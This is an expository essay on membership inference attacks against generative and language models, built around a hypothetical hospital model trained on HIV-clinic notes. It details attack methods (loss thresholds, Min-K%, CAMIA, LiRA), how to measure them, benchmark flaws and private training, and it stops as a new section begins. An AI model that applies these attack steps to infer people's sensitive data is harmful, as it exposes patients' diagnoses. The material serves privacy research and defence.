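# Membership inference leakage and the case for privacy-preserving model training

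## Training-data membership and the argument for private training

A membership inference attack uses a trained machine-learning model to decide whether a particular record, such as a photograph, a message or a medical note, was in the model's training data. The attacker already has a copy of the record, but learning that it was in the training data can reveal sensitive information about the person it describes, since many datasets are made up of people who have something in common.

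Suppose a hospital further trains a general text model on notes from its HIV clinic so that the model can draft letters for the clinic's doctors. An outsider has one patient's note, which mentions a blood test and a return visit in three months but not HIV. If the outsider can find out that the note was in the training data, they learn the patient's diagnosis, even though the model never reproduced any of the note. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) warned in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* that a clinical record's presence in the training data of a disease-related model can reveal that the patient has the disease.

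Researchers have built models similar to this hypothetical one. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained a text model on 378,035 identifiable notes from 26,948 patients, each with at least one sensitive diagnosis such as HIV. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) fine-tuned models on 10,000 patient records and then searched the models' outputs for health information. In *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*, Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021) ran membership attacks with text from hospital notes, much as the outsider with a note would.

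### Training and loss

The hospital's model is a generative model, which produces new text, images or other data resembling its training data. A text model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the tokens so far. To write, it picks one, appends it and repeats. During training, software feeds existing text to the model, checks the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it, often billions of them) to raise that probability.

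Loss is the number that training pushes down. It measures how badly the model predicts a record. For a text x of T tokens the usual definition is

loss(x) = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token to which it gave one in a hundred adds 4.6.

Records in the training data are members, and all others are non-members. Members tend to have lower loss because training directly reduces the loss on them, while it reduces the loss on a non-member only through features the non-member shares with members. If the hospital left a note from the HIV clinic out of the training data, the note's loss would still fall because the model would learn the clinic's drug names and abbreviations from other notes. Training would not lower the loss on details unique to that note, such as a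 cancelled ferry that delayed an appointment.

A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on unseen data. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, proved that overfitting is sufficient for membership inference but not necessary. To show that it is not necessary, they replaced the training procedure with a malicious one whose models generalized nearly as well as before but revealed membership exactly. Leakage without obvious overfitting can also occur without a malicious training procedure. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Auditing Data Provenance in Text-Generation Models*, found it in text models that were about as accurate on new text as on training text. These models ranked rare words much higher when the words appeared in a context from the training data.

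Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, measured the gap in loss between members and non-members on Llemr, a question-answering model that its builders had fine-tuned on hospital records. Across 10,000 question-answer pairs from the training data and 10,000 from held-out data, average loss was 1.962 for members and 2.216 for non-members, which is roughly the difference between choosing among seven equally likely tokens and choosing among nine. But the two groups overlap so heavily that a random member had a lower loss than a random non-member only 54% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The difference in averages is therefore little help to the outsider in the hospital case, who has only one note to judge.

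Builders usually train a model in two stages. They first pretrain it on a very large general dataset, mostly text from the web, and commonly go through that data only once, as Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) note in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They then fine-tune the pretrained model on a smaller, more specific dataset, often in several passes. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) attributes the frequent failure of attacks on pretrained models to the huge datasets and few passes, and reports that fine-tuned models are significantly more vulnerable. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) draws the same contrast. The hospital has therefore used its most sensitive data in the more vulnerable stage. Its model may also leak pretraining data. In *TMI! Finetuned Models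 Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data*, Abascal, Wu and colleagues (2023) inferred membership in a pretraining set by querying only the fine-tuned model.

### The membership game

To state precisely what it means for a model to leak membership, researchers borrow a device from cryptography, a game between an attacker and a referee. Yeom and colleagues gave the standard version. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, showed that it is equivalent to one in which a coin decides whether the record goes into the training data:

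1. The referee draws a training set from some population, leaving one place empty.
2. The referee draws two more records from the same population, a target and a stand-in.
3. A fair coin decides which of the two fills the empty place.
4. The referee trains the model.
5. The attacker receives the model and the target record, and guesses whether the target went in.

An attacker who ignores the model is right half the time. The usual score, called advantage, is twice the probability of a correct guess, minus one. It also equals the share of members the attacker flags (the true positive rate) minus the share of non-members the attacker flags (the false positive rate). An attacker who flags 30% of members and 10% of non-members is right 60% of the time and has an advantage of 0.2.

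The stand-in comes from the same population so that the test measures only what the model reveals. Suppose the outsider's note has the HIV clinic's letterhead on it. The outsider can then guess that the patient attended the clinic without using the model, so that guess isn't evidence of a leak from the model. When both notes come from the same clinic, the letterhead doesn't help, and any success beyond chance has to come from the model. The game is less realistic, though, because it uses a fair coin to decide membership. A real outsider starts from a prior, the probability that the record is a member before any attack, which may be far below one half. Salem and colleagues describe a variant of the game with an adjustable prior to account for this.

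The measured risk also depends on who picks the target. A random target gives the average risk, whereas a target chosen by the attacker gives something near the worst case, because the attacker will pick an unusual one. Jagannatha and colleagues found signs that patients with rarer disease profiles are more exposed than others, so a hospital's low average may not reflect the risk to its most exposed patients. Their attacks also gained a larger advantage when they pooled all the notes from one patient or one admission than when they used single snippets.

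### What the attacker can see

In the game as stated, the attacker receives the whole model. Real attackers often get less, depending on how the hospital releases the model. The hospital might offer a chat window that returns only text. It might offer an API that also returns the probability of each token, from which anyone can compute the loss. Or it might release the weights, so that the attacker can run the model privately and inspect its internals. A model that runs on users' own devices gives every user this last kind of access.

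The literature calls access to a model's weights white-box and access through queries black-box, but the second term is used loosely. Nemecek and colleagues call their attacker black-box even though it reads token probabilities, which many deployed services withhold. It therefore helps to check what kind of access researchers mean when they describe an attack as black-box.

More access to a model generally helps an attacker. Jagannatha and colleagues obtained their highest advantage, 7%, from a GPT-2 model by using its gradients, which show how each weight would change in a further training step. Their attacks on outputs alone did worse. But attacks can still succeed when the model's probabilities are withheld. Using only a ranked list of words, Song and Shmatikov could tell with high reliability whether a given user's texts had been used to train a model. They also did much better than chance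 against a translation model that returned a single word at a time. *Leaky Students* (2026), a study of models that learn from their own practice answers with another model's guidance, likewise detected membership through queries that return only text.

### Other privacy failures

Membership inference has four neighbours that people often confuse with it. They can occur together, but each can also occur alone.

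Memorization is a model's retention of particular training records. It is a property of the model, so it can exist without an attack. For example, a clinic's model that has retained a sentence from a patient's letter has memorized it, even if the clinic keeps the model on a locked machine that nobody uses.

Extraction means getting the model to output training text it has retained. The attacker can do this by prompting the model, without having a candidate record. Much of the output may not be specific to any one person. Ronaghi and colleagues found that 45% of the passages their model reproduced occurred in more than one patient's notes, and about 5% occurred in the notes of more than 8,000 patients. If a model outputs the standard line for a normal chest examination, it has reproduced training text, but no one can tell from that line whose notes the hospital used.

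Membership inference and extraction are separate even for a unique string. In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) divided a private dataset into 128 overlapping subsets, trained a model component on each, and added noise to the output to hide which subset was the real one. They also forced some components to memorize a planted string. An attacker could not tell whether the real subset contained the string, but the system still emitted it at essentially the same rate. Conversely, the outsider in the hospital example infers membership from a loss, without extracting anything. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation in pretrained models between how easily an example can be extracted and how well a membership attack works on it.

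Attribute inference starts from partial knowledge of a person and uses the model to fill in the rest. Ronaghi and colleagues gave their model a patient's name, date of birth, latest visit date, provider and practice location, and had it write a note. The notes separated HIV-positive from HIV-negative patients with an AUC of 0.82, meaning that a random positive patient had an 82% chance of scoring above a random negative one. To measure how much of this came from training on those patients, they ran the same test on patients outside the training data, matched on age, sex and number of notes. Presence in the training data accounted for 0.32 of the HIV AUC. When the attacker knew only public facts such as age and occupation, presence made no difference on average across the six diagnoses they tested.

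A model can support guesses about people whose data its builders never had. Shokri and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned a link between a visible trait and a genetic disease. Anyone can apply that link to a stranger, which is attribute inference with no membership involved. For this reason, Yeom and colleagues count as leakage only what an attacker learns about members beyond what the same method reveals about everyone else. Salem and colleagues say it is open to debate whether what the method reveals about people in general is a privacy harm at all.

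Re-identification means putting a name back on an anonymized record, and it does not require a model. A person who obtains the clinic's anonymized file might match a patient's occupation, town and family history against a local newspaper. In membership inference, the attacker starts with a known person's record and tries to determine whether it was in the model's training data. Removing names before training therefore does not rule out membership inference. Llemr's training records contained no names, and Nemecek and colleagues could still run their attacks on the model.

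### Where the attacks came from

Membership inference is older than the models it now targets. Geneticists used to assume that pooled data hid the people in the pool: a study could publish how common each genetic variant was among its participants without exposing any of them. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed otherwise. At each of some 500,000 positions in the genome they computed

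D = |Y − Pop| − |Y − M|

where Y is the frequency of a variant in one person (0, 0.5 or 1), Pop is its frequency in a reference population and M is its frequency in the mixture. D is positive when the person lies closer to the mixture than to the reference population. Say the person's value is 1, the reference frequency is 0.500 and the mixture's is 0.505. D is then 0.005, which means nothing by itself, but half a million such nudges in the same direction mean a lot. The method picked out people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA in a mixture. Many attacks on models keep this design, with a similar model as the point of comparison in place of the reference population.

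Shokri and colleagues extended the question to machine learning. They attacked classifiers, models that sort records into categories, which they had built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services. They trained imitations of each target on data they controlled, learned from these how outputs differ between members and non-members, and used those differences to infer which records were in the real target's training data. On models trained on retail purchases, the attack reached a median accuracy of 94% against Google's service and 74% against Amazon's. On hospital discharge records from Texas, its accuracy exceeded 70%.

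*LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis and colleagues, 2017) showed that membership inference also works on generative models, which had looked harder to attack because an image generator does not report its confidence in a label. The targets were mostly generative adversarial networks, which pair a generator with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell real images from generated ones. An overfitted discriminator is more confident about images it has trained on. With access to the target's parameters, the attack identified every member of the training set. When the attackers had only generated samples, they trained their own discriminator and identified up to about 80% of the members.

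Those numbers come from datasets that are small by present standards. The largest in LOGAN had 88,702 images. In 2025, Hayes and colleagues trained text models on up to 50 million examples, and under ordinary training conditions their attacks never reached an AUC of 0.7. The early work established that generative models can leak membership, but it gives little idea of how much current models leak.

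### The argument

From these attacks a case has grown up for changing how builders make generative models. It has four premises:

1. **Leakage persists.** Generative models made in the usual way still let attackers distinguish members from non-members better than chance.
2. **The leakage does harm.** What attackers learn, or what they can do with it, injures people whose data went into the model.
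3. **Partial fixes do not suffice.** Measures such as filtering the data or restricting access may lower leakage in tests, but they prove no limit on it, and attackers can get past them.
4. **Private training is available at an acceptable cost.** Builders can train with a proved limit on leakage, in practice through differential privacy, which bounds how much one unit of data can change the probability of any result of training.

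The conclusion is that builders should change how they make models.

Each premise can hold for some models and not for others, and the conclusion applies only to models for which all of them hold. If attacks succeed on fine-tuned models and mostly fail on pretrained ones, the argument applies to the hospital but perhaps not to the company that supplied the original model. Harm depends on what the attacker already knew. If the outsider's note had mentioned HIV, proving that it was in the training data would have revealed little more.

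The dispute over private training is partly about how much loss of usefulness is acceptable. Jagannatha and colleagues trained clinical models with differential privacy, brought most measured leakage below 1% and still improved the models' performance on clinical text. *Leaky Students* reports that private fine-tuning reduced its attack to near chance, but with smaller gains in usefulness. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani object that private training sacrifices usefulness to protect against an attacker who holds the weights, when most deployed models expose only their outputs.

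The premises also don't show that private training is better than other ways of changing how models are made. One alternative is trust-first construction, in which builders decide before training which data may enter and who must be trusted with it. Somebody could accept that leakage is real, harmful and hard to patch, and conclude instead that the hospital should keep the HIV notes out of the model.

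People often argue that leakage *requires* private training, but "requires" has at least three senses. In the technical sense, private training is required if nothing else can provide the protection a builder has promised. Without private training, it is much harder to keep a promise of a proven limit on leakage than a promise that known attacks will fail.

The legal sense depends on what a statute or regulator requires. In 2021 Jagannatha and colleagues complained that neither American nor European health-privacy law gave explicit guidance on leakage through released models. Regulators have since said more. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) connects membership-attack measurements to guidance from European and British data-protection authorities, and to the "reasonably likely" standard that European law applies to singling out a person.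 On its face, that standard requires less than a mathematical proof.

Finally, private training may be required in the sense that a prudent builder would choose it, given the likelihood of an attack, the damage it would do and the burden of preventing it. A hospital could be unwise to release the model even if the release were legal and the hospital had promised its patients nothing specific.

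## How membership attacks work and how success is measured

A membership attack computes a score from the target model's behaviour on a record and flags the record as a member of the training data if the score passes a threshold. Attacks differ mainly in how they judge whether a score is unusual. The attack that needs the least compute applies the same threshold to every record, while the one that needs the most trains many other models to estimate how each record scores when it is in the training data and when it isn't.

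### A threshold on loss

Yeom and colleagues proposed the simplest attack, which computes a record's loss and flags the record as a member if the loss is below a cutoff. It needs one query and no model other than the target. Their cutoff was the target model's expected loss on its training data. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) shows that an attacker can instead choose the cutoff to suit a goal, such as flagging only 1% of non-members. The attacker can, for example, take records known not to be in the training data and lower the cutoff until only 1% of them are flagged.

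The attack can fail because loss depends on how predictable a record is as well as on whether the model trained on it. In the hospital example, a routine note saying that the patient is well and should return in three months will have a low loss either way, while a note about a strange accident will have a high loss even if it was in the training data. A single cutoff therefore tends to flag the routine note and miss the strange one. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, add that a well-trained model also predicts unseen text accurately, so the attack produces many false positives.

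### Calibration without extra models

Calibration means correcting a score for the difficulty of the record. Several methods do it with nothing but the record and the target model.

The zlib attack divides the loss by the record's size after compression with zlib, a common compression program. Repetitive text is easy to predict and also compresses well, so the small divisor offsets the low loss.

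Min-K% looks only at the tokens that the model found least likely, for example the bottom 20%, and averages their log-probabilities. The idea is that unseen text usually contains a few tokens that take the model by surprise, and that training on a text removes most of those surprises. A refinement, Min-K%++, first rescales each token's log-probability:

score(xₜ) = (log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) − μ) / σ

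where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities that the model gives to all possible tokens at that position. This matters at places where almost any word could follow, because a low probability there is no sign that the text is new.

Another method is to make small changes to the record and measure how much the loss rises. If the record says "the cancelled ferry" and the model is much worse at predicting "the delayed ferry", it may have trained on the original wording. Wu and Cao object that the attacker has to set the threshold by hand and can't easily keep the changes consistent across records. They object similarly to Min-K%, whose accuracy depends on the attacker's choice of k and threshold.

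### Context-aware scoring

All of these methods reduce a text to one average. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2024) argues that the average hides where in the text the model relies on memory. The paper's attack, CAMIA, uses the whole sequence of token losses instead.

Brave's *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs*, a post from the browser company that employed most of the researchers, illustrates the idea with the name Harry Potter. If a passage has already mentioned Harry Potter several times, any competent model will predict "Potter" after "Harry", so the low loss is no evidence that the model was trained on the passage. If the passage consists only of the word "Harry", a confident prediction of "Potter" is better evidence that the model was trained on the text.

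CAMIA works in four steps:

1. The attacker runs the record through the target model and writes down the loss on every token.
2. From this sequence the attacker computes several signals. One is the average loss over the first 200 tokens, where members and non-members differ most. Others are how fast the loss falls, how irregular it is, and how many tokens have a loss below a set value. The attacker also repeats the text and checks how much the loss drops on the repeat. It tends to drop less for members, because the model already predicts them well.
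3. The attacker compares each signal with its values on known non-members, and records what share of them look at least as much like members. Adding up these shares gives a combined score. An attacker who also has some known members can train a small classifier to weigh the signals instead.
4. The attacker flags the record if the result passes a threshold.

Counting low-loss tokens prevents one high-loss token from distorting the result, as it can when losses are averaged. In one training text that switched from English to Bulgarian, the token at the switch had a loss of 484.2, which raised the average loss to 9.33. A plain loss threshold would then wrongly classify the text as a non-member.

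Chang and colleagues tested CAMIA on Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, a large public text collection. Brave reports that, for the Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights and text from ArXiv papers, CAMIA caught 32.00% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. The earlier attack in the comparison caught 20.11%. CAMIA takes about 38 minutes on one graphics processor to score 1,000 such texts. It also needs token losses and a supply of known non-members similar to the target's training data. Having known members helped too, as the version with a trained classifier in the 2024 paper caught 33% of members in this test, compared with 24% for the version that used only non-members.

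### The likelihood ratio attack

An attacker can measure a record's difficulty more directly with a second model, called the reference model. The basic version of this attack subtracts the reference model's loss on the record from the target's loss. If both losses are low, the difference is near zero, but if only the target's loss is low, the text was probably in the target's training data. The reference model has to resemble the target closely for this to work. When Chang and colleagues used an unrelated public model as the reference for the same ArXiv texts, they identified 5% of members at a 1% false positive rate, fewer than the 13% they identified with a plain loss threshold.

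Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, developed this idea into the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA. It treats membership as a choice between two hypotheses. Under one of them, the target is a typical model that trained on the record. Under the other, it is a typical model that didn't. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, says that the best test at any fixed false positive rate compares how probable the observation is under each hypothesis. Nobody can compute the probability of an entire model, so LiRA compares the probability of a single number, the target's confidence on the record:

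1. The attacker collects data similar to the target's training data and trains a set of reference models on random samples of it, half with the record and half without.
2. The attacker computes each reference model's confidence p on the record, meaning the probability it gives to the correct answer, and converts it to φ = log(p / (1 − p)). Values of φ follow a bell curve fairly closely, which neither p nor the loss does.
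3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the models that trained on the record, with mean μ_in and standard deviation σ_in, and another to the models that didn't, with μ_out and σ_out.
4. The attacker measures φ on the target model and computes

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ; μ_out, σ_out²)

where N is the height of the bell curve at φ. The attacker flags the record if Λ is above a threshold.

An invented example shows the arithmetic, with losses in place of φ for simplicity. Suppose the outsider in the hospital case trains reference models and finds that the patient's note has an average loss of 2.0 when it is in the training data and 2.4 when it isn't, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both cases. The hospital's model has a loss of 2.1 on the note. The two curves have the same width, so the ratio depends only on the distances from the two averages:

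Λ = exp(−(2.1 − 2.0)² / (2 · 0.2²)) / exp(−(2.1 − 2.4)² / (2 · 0.2²)) = exp(−0.125) / exp(−1.125) = e ≈ 2.7

The observed loss is 2.7 times as likely if the note was in the training data as if it was not. To turn this into a probability of membership, the outsider needs a prior. If the prior was 10%, the odds were 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 2.7 gives about 0.30 to 1, or a probability of 23%. The attack has more than doubled the outsider's estimate, but the note is still probably a non-member.

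Suppose a second patient's note also has a loss of 2.1 on the hospital's model, but this note is easier, and its loss averages 1.7 when it is in the training data and 2.1 when it isn't. The ratio is then about 0.14, which lowers a 10% prior to 1.5%. A loss threshold would classify both notes the same way.

LiRA's drawback is the computation it requires. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 reference models for most of their experiments, which was feasible because a model of small images took six minutes to train. They also describe a lighter version that uses only models trained without the record, so the attacker can prepare them before choosing which record to test. This version checks how rarely those models are as confident as the target model, and at a false positive rate of 0.1% it caught at most a fifth fewer members than the full attack. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and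 Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) count an attack as disproportionate if it takes as much computation as training the target model. By that standard, LiRA is impractical against a large pretrained model, although Hayes and colleagues have run it at considerable scale to find out what a well-funded attacker could do. It is more realistic against a small fine-tuned model like the hospital's.

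### Why average scores mislead

A stricter threshold lowers both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Plotting one against the other for all possible thresholds gives the ROC curve, and the AUC is the area under it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation of members from non-members gives 1.

Early studies mostly reported either AUC or accuracy on an equal mix of members and non-members. Carlini and colleagues objected that both measures are averages, and compared two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, while the other has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, but the first exposes some people completely and the second is useless.

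The same thing happens with real attacks. Carlini and colleagues tested a loss threshold on a model that classifies small images and found that it was right 60% of the time overall. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack most confidently labels as members, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, which it labels as non-members, it was right every time. The attack was good at identifying images that were not in the training data, which is rarely a threat to anyone.

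For this reason, Carlini and colleagues proposed reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. Attacks rank differently by this measure than by accuracy. An older attack with 53.5% accuracy identified 2.2% of members at that false positive rate, while the loss threshold, with 59.4% accuracy, identified none. LiRA identified 8.4%. Its lead was much smaller on a text model trained for 20 passes over its data, where it identified 1.4% of members and the two best earlier attacks identified 1.0% and 1.1%.

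The CAMIA results also show this difference. In the 2024 paper, CAMIA's AUC on ArXiv text was close to that of the plain loss threshold, at 0.81 versus 0.78, but at a 1% false positive rate CAMIA identified more than twice as many members as the loss threshold did.

Low false positive rates take a lot of data to measure. In a test with 1,000 non-members, a rate of 1% is ten records wrongly labeled as members, and a rate of 0.1% is one. A small difference between two attacks at such rates may be due to chance.

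### From error rates to precision

Someone who has just flagged a record wants to know how likely it is to be a member. This probability is the attack's precision, and it depends on the prior p as well as on the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR):

precision = p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR)

The numerator is the share of all records that are members and get flagged. The denominator adds the non-members that get flagged by mistake.

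CAMIA's reported true-positive rate on ArXiv text was 32%, at a false-positive rate of 1%. With equal numbers of members and non-members, as in most experiments, its precision would be 97%. If only 10% of the candidates were members, precision would be 0.032 / (0.032 + 0.009), or about 78%. If only 0.1% were members, it would be about 3%, because the attack would flag about 31 non-members for every member it flagged.

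The low prior may be the realistic one for the hospital. If one in a thousand of its patients attends the HIV clinic and the outsider knows only that the person is a patient, a positive result from an attack this strong still leaves a 97% chance that the person's note was not in the training data. An outsider with other reasons for suspicion starts from a higher prior and learns more.

Jebreel and colleagues reviewed attacks on classifiers with this formula. They assumed a prior of 10%, which they consider generous to attackers, and required a precision of at least 95%, so that a person whose record was flagged could not plausibly deny being in the data. To meet that standard, an attack must flag members at no less than 171 times the rate at which it flags non-members. This is impossible at a false positive rate of 1%, because even an attack that caught every member would have a precision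 of only 92%. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, an attack would have to catch 17% of members. A much lower precision could be enough for someone who only wants a shortlist of people to look into.

### Attacks that detect the date

These calculations assume that researchers measured the error rates correctly, and for many attacks on text models they didn't. The membership game draws members and non-members from the same population, so that an attacker can tell them apart only by using the model. Researchers who attack a model someone else released can't choose its training data, so many of them took old texts as likely members and texts from after the model's training as certain non-members.

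The best-known test set of this kind, WikiMIA, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 and its non-members from pages from 2023 onwards. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed that the two groups can be told apart without using the model under attack. They looked for dates in each text and guessed "member" if none was from 2023 or later. At a false positive rate of 5%, this caught 52.3% of members, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack. A classifier that used only the words in each text caught 94.7%.

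Similar guessing rules beat the published attacks on seven other test sets. In one, the members were scientific papers from many years and the non-members were papers from March 2023. Guessing "member" whenever a paper cited nothing from 2022 or later identified 10.6% of members without mislabeling any non-members, while the best published attack identified 5.9% and mislabeled 1% of non-members. Comparing the March papers only with papers from February reduced the problem but did not remove it. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4", which was released that month, or "iccvfinalcopy", a term tied to a conference with a March deadline.

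Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) independently reached the same conclusion in *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*. Their word-count classifier separated WikiMIA's members from its non-members with an AUC of 0.99, mainly by using mentions of years such as 2014 and 2023. They also tried the classifier on books all first published between 1850 and 1910 but added to Project Gutenberg at different times. It still reached 0.997, because the site's standard text at the start and end of each book had changed. After they cut the first and last tenth of every book, its AUC fell to 0.89.

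These findings show that an attack could score well on the tests by detecting a text's date instead of its membership, but they don't prove that the published attacks fail. Meeus and colleagues counted at least ten new attacks that relied on such tests, and the practice has continued. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) used an updated WikiMIA while acknowledging that the update probably has the same fault, and *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) still reported results on the original.

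CAMIA's test set has a less obvious version of the problem. It comes from MIMIR, a benchmark that starts from a random split of the Pile into training and held-out text, so dates don't help distinguish members from non-members. But many held-out texts share long passages with the training data, so the non-members that overlapped most were removed. This filtering makes the split less random, because the remaining non-members are unusual texts. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) still describes the benchmark as free of large differences between the two groups because of the random split.

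The version of MIMIR that Chang and colleagues mainly used includes a non-member only if less than 20% of its seven-word sequences occur in the training data. On the ArXiv part of that version, Meeus and colleagues' classifier reached an AUC of 0.73 without access to the target model. On ArXiv text from the random split without this filter, its AUC was 0.50.

CAMIA's 32% is therefore hard to interpret. Chang and colleagues ran a word-based classifier that also reached an AUC of 0.73 but caught no members at a 1% false positive rate, so the words alone don't obviously account for CAMIA's success at that rate. But they did not design their classifier to pick out a few certain cases, whereas Das and colleagues did this by searching for rare words that give members away. The results on MIMIR's other versions are more informative. With a milder filter that left the word-based classifier at an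 AUC of 0.50, CAMIA caught at most 4% of ArXiv members at a 1% false positive rate. With the mildest filter it caught about 1%, the same as guessing. Chang and colleagues attribute the decline to the greater overlap between members and non-members, which does make the task harder. But if 4% is closer to the truth, CAMIA's precision at a 10% prior is 31% instead of 78%.

### Random inclusion

Choosing the training records at random, and filtering neither members nor non-members afterwards, solves both problems. The two groups then differ only by chance, so an attack that reliably does better than guessing must be getting information from the model.

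Researchers can rarely afford to pretrain a large model just to test membership attacks, so *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses models that already exist. Builders usually shuffle their data before training, and some save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. A model at a given checkpoint has trained on everything before that point in the shuffled order and on nothing after it. The texts just before and just after that point are therefore a random split. The builders had also removed duplicates from the entire collection before shuffling it, so deduplication affected both groups equally.

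Wang and colleagues applied this to Pythia at step 97,000 of 143,000, shortly before the end of the model's first pass through its data. They first checked that word-based classifiers could not separate the two groups (scores ranged from 0.490 to 0.505). They then ran six published attacks, including the loss threshold, zlib, Min-K% and Min-K%++, on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. No attack had an AUC significantly above 0.5. The highest was 0.513, with a standard error of about 0.013, so the test could have missed a very weak signal, but not one as strong as the 0.78 that the loss threshold had reached on the filtered ArXiv texts.

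CheckMIABench did not include CAMIA. It also left out LiRA, which would have required pretraining many reference models. Wang and colleagues point out that some kinds of text, such as computer code, may be more exposed than average. The method works only for models whose developers publish the data, the checkpoints and the exact training order, and Llama's developers, for example, do not.

Meeus and colleagues recommend another approach, planting artificial text in the training data. The builders of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion weights, let researchers insert computer-generated passages into its training data, and the researchers could generate more passages of the same kind to serve as non-members. The best attack that compared the model with a reference reached an AUC of only 0.54 when a passage occurred 10 times in the training data, and 0.70 when it occurred 1,000 times. Because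 the passages are stranger than ordinary writing, these results are probably closer to the worst case than to the typical one.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) did the same with real documents in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a late stage of the training of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, using the same data in the same order except for some substitutions. They randomly chose one document to insert from each of 7,814 pairs matched by source, length and difficulty. The institute's own model was a nearly ideal reference because it had trained on the same data without the inserted documents.

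With this reference, an attack on documents that the model had seen once reached an AUC of 0.767, but it identified only 3.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate. If 10% of the tested documents were members, about 30% of those it flagged would be members. Setting a separate threshold for each type of document raised the share of members identified to 16.5%. Attacks without a reference model had AUCs within 0.07 of 0.5, the value for random guessing. No real attacker would have such a good reference, so the experiment suggests that attacks on documents seen once are not weak just because of poor methods.

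The experiment also shows why an attacker needs non-members for comparison even with a near-perfect reference. The extra training made the model better at predicting scientific papers in general. The log-probability of papers that were never inserted rose by 0.042 per token, and insertion added only another 0.023. An attacker who looked only at the difference between the two models would have mistaken the general improvement for membership.

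### Near-duplicates

A coin flip decides whether a particular record goes into the training data, but not what else the data contains. News agencies sell the same article to many papers, websites copy each other, and people reuse paragraphs with small changes. If a model was trained on one paper's version of an article but not another's, the usual definition counts the second version as a non-member, even though the model's output on it may look just like its output on a member.

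In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often near-duplicates in the training data mislead an attack. They tested all four combinations of whether the exact record was in the training data and whether a near-duplicate was. Standard tests compare only two of these, the one where the record alone was present and the one where neither was. Standard tests therefore set the threshold using records with nothing similar in the training data, and the false positive rate they report holds only for such records.

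The experiment used 200 news articles with naturally occurring near-duplicates and a Pythia model that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on news. When neither the article nor a near-duplicate was in the training data, LiRA wrongly flagged 1% of articles, as intended. When only a near-duplicate was in the training data, it flagged 99.7%, so a positive result was no longer evidence that the model had trained on the exact article. This problem did not occur for articles without near-duplicates. Simpler attacks such as Min-K% made the same mistake nearly as often. Paraphrases that shared the meaning but not the wording had little effect. At a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives, the attack flagged 10% of their originals.

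Removing near-duplicates before training did not solve the problem, because any such procedure needs a similarity cutoff and leaves in texts that fall below it. Liu and colleagues removed texts that were at least 80% alike and trained again. The attack still wrongly flagged more than 90% of the articles whose near-duplicates fell below the cutoff.

The effect on precision can be large even if near-duplicates are uncommon. Suppose 10% of the non-members an attacker tests have a near-duplicate in the training data. The overall false positive rate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99.7%, or about 11%. At a 10% prior, an attack that caught every member would have a precision of 51%, compared with 92% at the nominal 1% false positive rate.

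The model retains some trace of the exact text. In an experiment with Wikipedia articles, the attacker knew that a near-duplicate of an article was in the training data and set the threshold accordingly. The attacker could then tell almost perfectly whether the exact article was there too, but real attackers seldom know about the near-duplicate. Liu and colleagues conclude that a positive membership test shows only that the model trained on the record or something very close to it, which weakens such tests as evidence in copyright disputes.

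The effect on privacy depends on whose text the near-duplicate is. Suppose the hospital trained its model on a patient's May note, and the outsider has the same patient's nearly identical August note. Flagging the August note as training data is technically a mistake, but the outsider still learns the diagnosis. If the outsider instead has a different patient's note that a doctor wrote from the same template, flagging it leads the outsider to a false conclusion about someone who may never have been to the HIV clinic.

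## How much pretrained language models leak

The argument's first premise, that generative models leak membership, has the least support for pretrained language models. These models also train on data from the most people, since pretraining draws on a large part of the public web.

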